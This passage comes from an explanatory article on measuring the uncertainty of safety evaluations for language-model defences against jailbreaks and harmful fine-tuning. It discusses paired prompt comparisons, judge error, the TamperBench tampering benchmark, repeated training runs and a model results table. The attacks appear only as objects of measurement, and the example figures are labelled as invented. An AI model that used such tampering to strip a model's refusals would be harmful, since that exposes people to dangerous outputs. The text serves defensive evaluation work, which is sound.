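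More training and evaluation runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test prompts. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with different chances of success, the total variance was 9 squared percentage points, of which 3.3 was variance between reruns on the same prompts. The other 5.7, equivalent to a standard error of 2.4 points, came from the choice of prompts. That error remains in any claim about similar prompts outside the test, and only testing more prompts can reduce it.

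When the aim is to compare two defences, testing them on the same prompts removes much of this error. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 prompts against defence A and on 10 against defence B (invented numbers). If the teams had used different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.16/100 + 0.09/100), or 5.0 points. With the same prompts, only those on which the defences disagree matter. Suppose 12 prompts succeed only against A and 2 succeed only against B. With b and c for these two counts, the standard error is

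√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(14 − 1)/100 = 3.6 points

The 95% interval for the difference narrows from about 0–20 points to about 3–17 points, with no extra computing. The calculation requires the labels for every prompt, which is another reason to keep them.

Pairing doesn't reduce the noise from training. The range of 3 to 17 points applies only to these two checkpoints, and retraining either defence could change the difference by more than that. Giving both defences the same training seed rarely helps, because different recipes use the seed's random numbers in different ways.

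### Guidelines for safety evaluations

Beyer and colleagues published the final version of their critique of safety evaluations as a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. As an example of how little a small test set can show, they calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true rate. Their guidelines cover five areas:

- Researchers should use larger test sets and avoid choosing their own subsets. New test sets should come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and main claims should rest on the full set.
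- They should standardise and document technical details such as the chat template and the numerical precision of the weights. In one experiment, reasonable choices of such details moved the success rate of the same attack between 71% and 85%.
- Comparisons should hold either the attack's budget or its success rate constant, and defence papers should report refusals of harmless requests.
- They should sample answers as a deployed system would, use several judges, and check some labels by hand. About 100 answers per new method would be manageable.
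- Conferences should make reproducibility requirements mandatory for each subfield, and reviewers should reject papers that ignore them.

Judges can introduce errors that reruns cannot average out. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 answers. The judges were on average only slightly better than chance in the adversarial conditions typical of robustness tests. Checking a hundred answers by hand could therefore be more useful than doing another five runs.

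The five guidelines support reporting uncertainty but don't set a minimum number of training runs. That is reasonable, since the right number depends on σ and δ, but a paper could follow all five and still report results from only one trained model.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small test sets make research faster and more affordable for groups with little money, since some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries for each prompt. One influential paper showed with only 50 prompts that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. In tests of general knowledge, 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate the result of over 15,000. Machine learning has also made rapid progress with flawed measures, for example in image generation.

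A small test is enough to detect a large effect. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 10% on separate sets of 50 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the drop is about six standard errors. A drop from 15% to 10% would be less than one standard error. But many papers use tests this small to rank defences that differ by a few points.

Beyer and colleagues also respond to the argument that smaller evaluations save resources. When every paper uses its own subset and settings, later researchers have to rerun all the earlier methods to compare them, which takes more resources overall than one team saves.

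### TamperBench as a common test

TamperBench is meant to avoid that duplication for defences of open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues built it because four well-known defence papers had each used different safety tests, so nobody could compare their results. They also cite a review that found papers often claimed resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defences had withstood only several hundred in independent tests.

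The software applies the same nine types of tampering to every model. For most types, it tries 40 combinations of settings, discards any that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, and reports the most harmful result that remains. The 10% limit excludes attacks that remove a model's refusals but leave it unable to give useful answers.

It also shows a loss of capability that a safety score alone would miss. The released TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only 24% when a language model graded the content.

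The 40 trials use different settings, so they do not measure the run-to-run standard deviation needed to interpret small differences. For example, when Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not fall on two others. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear whether the 0.06 drop is a small benefit or noise.

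The 10% limit has a similar problem. For a model that scores 45%, the limit is a drop of 4.5 points. The test uses 560 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the difference, but chance could still decide whether a trial near the limit counts.

Standardising the defences was harder than standardising the attacks. Hossain and colleagues wrote or adapted code for seven defences and checked it against earlier results. They measured a harmfulness rate of 7% for T-Vaccine, while the original paper reported about 15%, but they accepted the check as successful because the defence worked in both cases. For RSN-Tune, they found no evidence of a benefit with either their own code or the original code. A shared benchmark makes such discrepancies visible, but repeated runs are still needed to tell which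 are larger than the noise.

### When a team cannot afford more training runs

The strongest practical objection to repeating runs is the compute they need, but large effects need fewer runs. Even with a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives only three runs of each model to detect a 50-point drop, and DACE's lead over MAGIC was convincing with three seeds. Three runs may be enough to show that a defence usually works, but they can't show that it is reliable, because a large average effect can hide occasional failures. If 30% of training runs produce a model with no protection, three runs will all look good about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

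A laboratory will not repeat the whole training process for one of the largest models just to put an error bar on its refusal rate. It may be able to repeat only the safety training, starting from the same pretrained weights, which would measure the noise in the stage that matters most for the defence. If that is also too expensive, it can repeat the evaluation, study smaller models, or make a narrower claim.

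Repeating part of the evaluation can take fairly little compute. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents with 155 cases, repeated 60 of them twice after the main evaluation. The number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs for 16 of the 30 risk categories. The results are less stable than this suggests, because each category had only two repeated cases on average, and a count can stay the same while different cases succeed. A table of the outcome for each case in each run would be more informative.

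*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses four repeats to show how the result depends on the number of tries. If k of the four runs on a case were compromised, then the chance that a random selection of n runs includes at least one of them is

1 − C(4 − k, n)/C(4, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reported rate for n tries is the average of this over all cases. In an invented example with 100 cases, 80 are never compromised, 10 are compromised once, 5 twice and 5 every time. The rate is 10% for one try, 14% for two and 20% for four, all from the same 400 runs. Zero compromises in four runs rule out only success rates above about 53% at the 95% level.

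Using smaller models makes it possible to repeat the training itself, but the results may not apply to larger models. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.81 for the 8-billion version. For Llama 3, the scores were 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion. The small models indicated that the large ones would be vulnerable, but run-to-run noise could still differ between sizes even where average scores are similar.

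One trained model is enough to support a narrow claim, such as "This checkpoint had an attack success rate of 10% over five attack runs." Researchers need several trained models to support the broader claim that "This training method lowers the attack success rate to 10%."

Users of a finished model often need the narrow claim. Large laboratories publish safety results in system cards, which are reports on particular models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) covers one model. The relevant interval for a system card comes from repeating the attacks and answers on the released model. Readers can treat an error bar in a card as a run-to-run interval only if the card states what the laboratory repeated.

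### A model results table

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, is a good example of careful reporting with few runs. The researchers ran one attack condition three times for two models on 90 cases. They reported the mean, the standard deviation and a 95% prediction interval for one more run. One case gave no usable result in one run, so they left it out of all three runs for that model to keep the runs comparable. They acknowledge that three runs may be too few. With three runs, the prediction interval extends almost five standard deviations either side of the mean.

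The following table does the same for a defence that the team was able to retrain. All the numbers are invented. The team trained five models with different training seeds, kept the final checkpoint of each, and attacked each model once with a new attack seed. It used the same 200 harmful prompts every time and measured the undefended model again alongside each run.

| Training seed | Attack seed | Harmful answers / prompts scored | Prompts excluded | Attack success rate | Undefended model | Harmless requests refused |
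|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 18/198 | 2 | 9.1% | 61.0% | 4% |
| 2 | 12 | 30/200 | 0 | 15.0% | 59.5% | 3% |
| 3 | 13 | 22/199 | 1 | 11.1% | 62.5% | 6% |
| 4 | 14 | 26/200 | 0 | 13.0% | 60.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 15 | 16/197 | 3 | 8.1% | 62.0% | 3% |
| Mean | | | | 11.3% | 61.0% | 4.0% |
| Standard deviation | | | | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |

The accompanying text could read:

> We trained five defended models and attacked each once, using different training and attack seeds for each run. Their mean attack success rate was 11.3% (standard deviation 2.8 points, 95% confidence interval for the mean 7.8% to 14.7%), compared with 61.0% for the undefended model on the same 200 prompts. The worst of the five reached 15.0%. We excluded 6 of 1,000 answers because the judge returned no readable verdict; counting all six as harmful would raise the mean to 11.8%. The interval covers variation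 between runs on these prompts but not the choice of prompts.

If the team could train only one model, it would list five attack seeds for that checkpoint in the table and write "this checkpoint" instead of "the defended models". The worst result would then be the highest of five attacks on one model, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.
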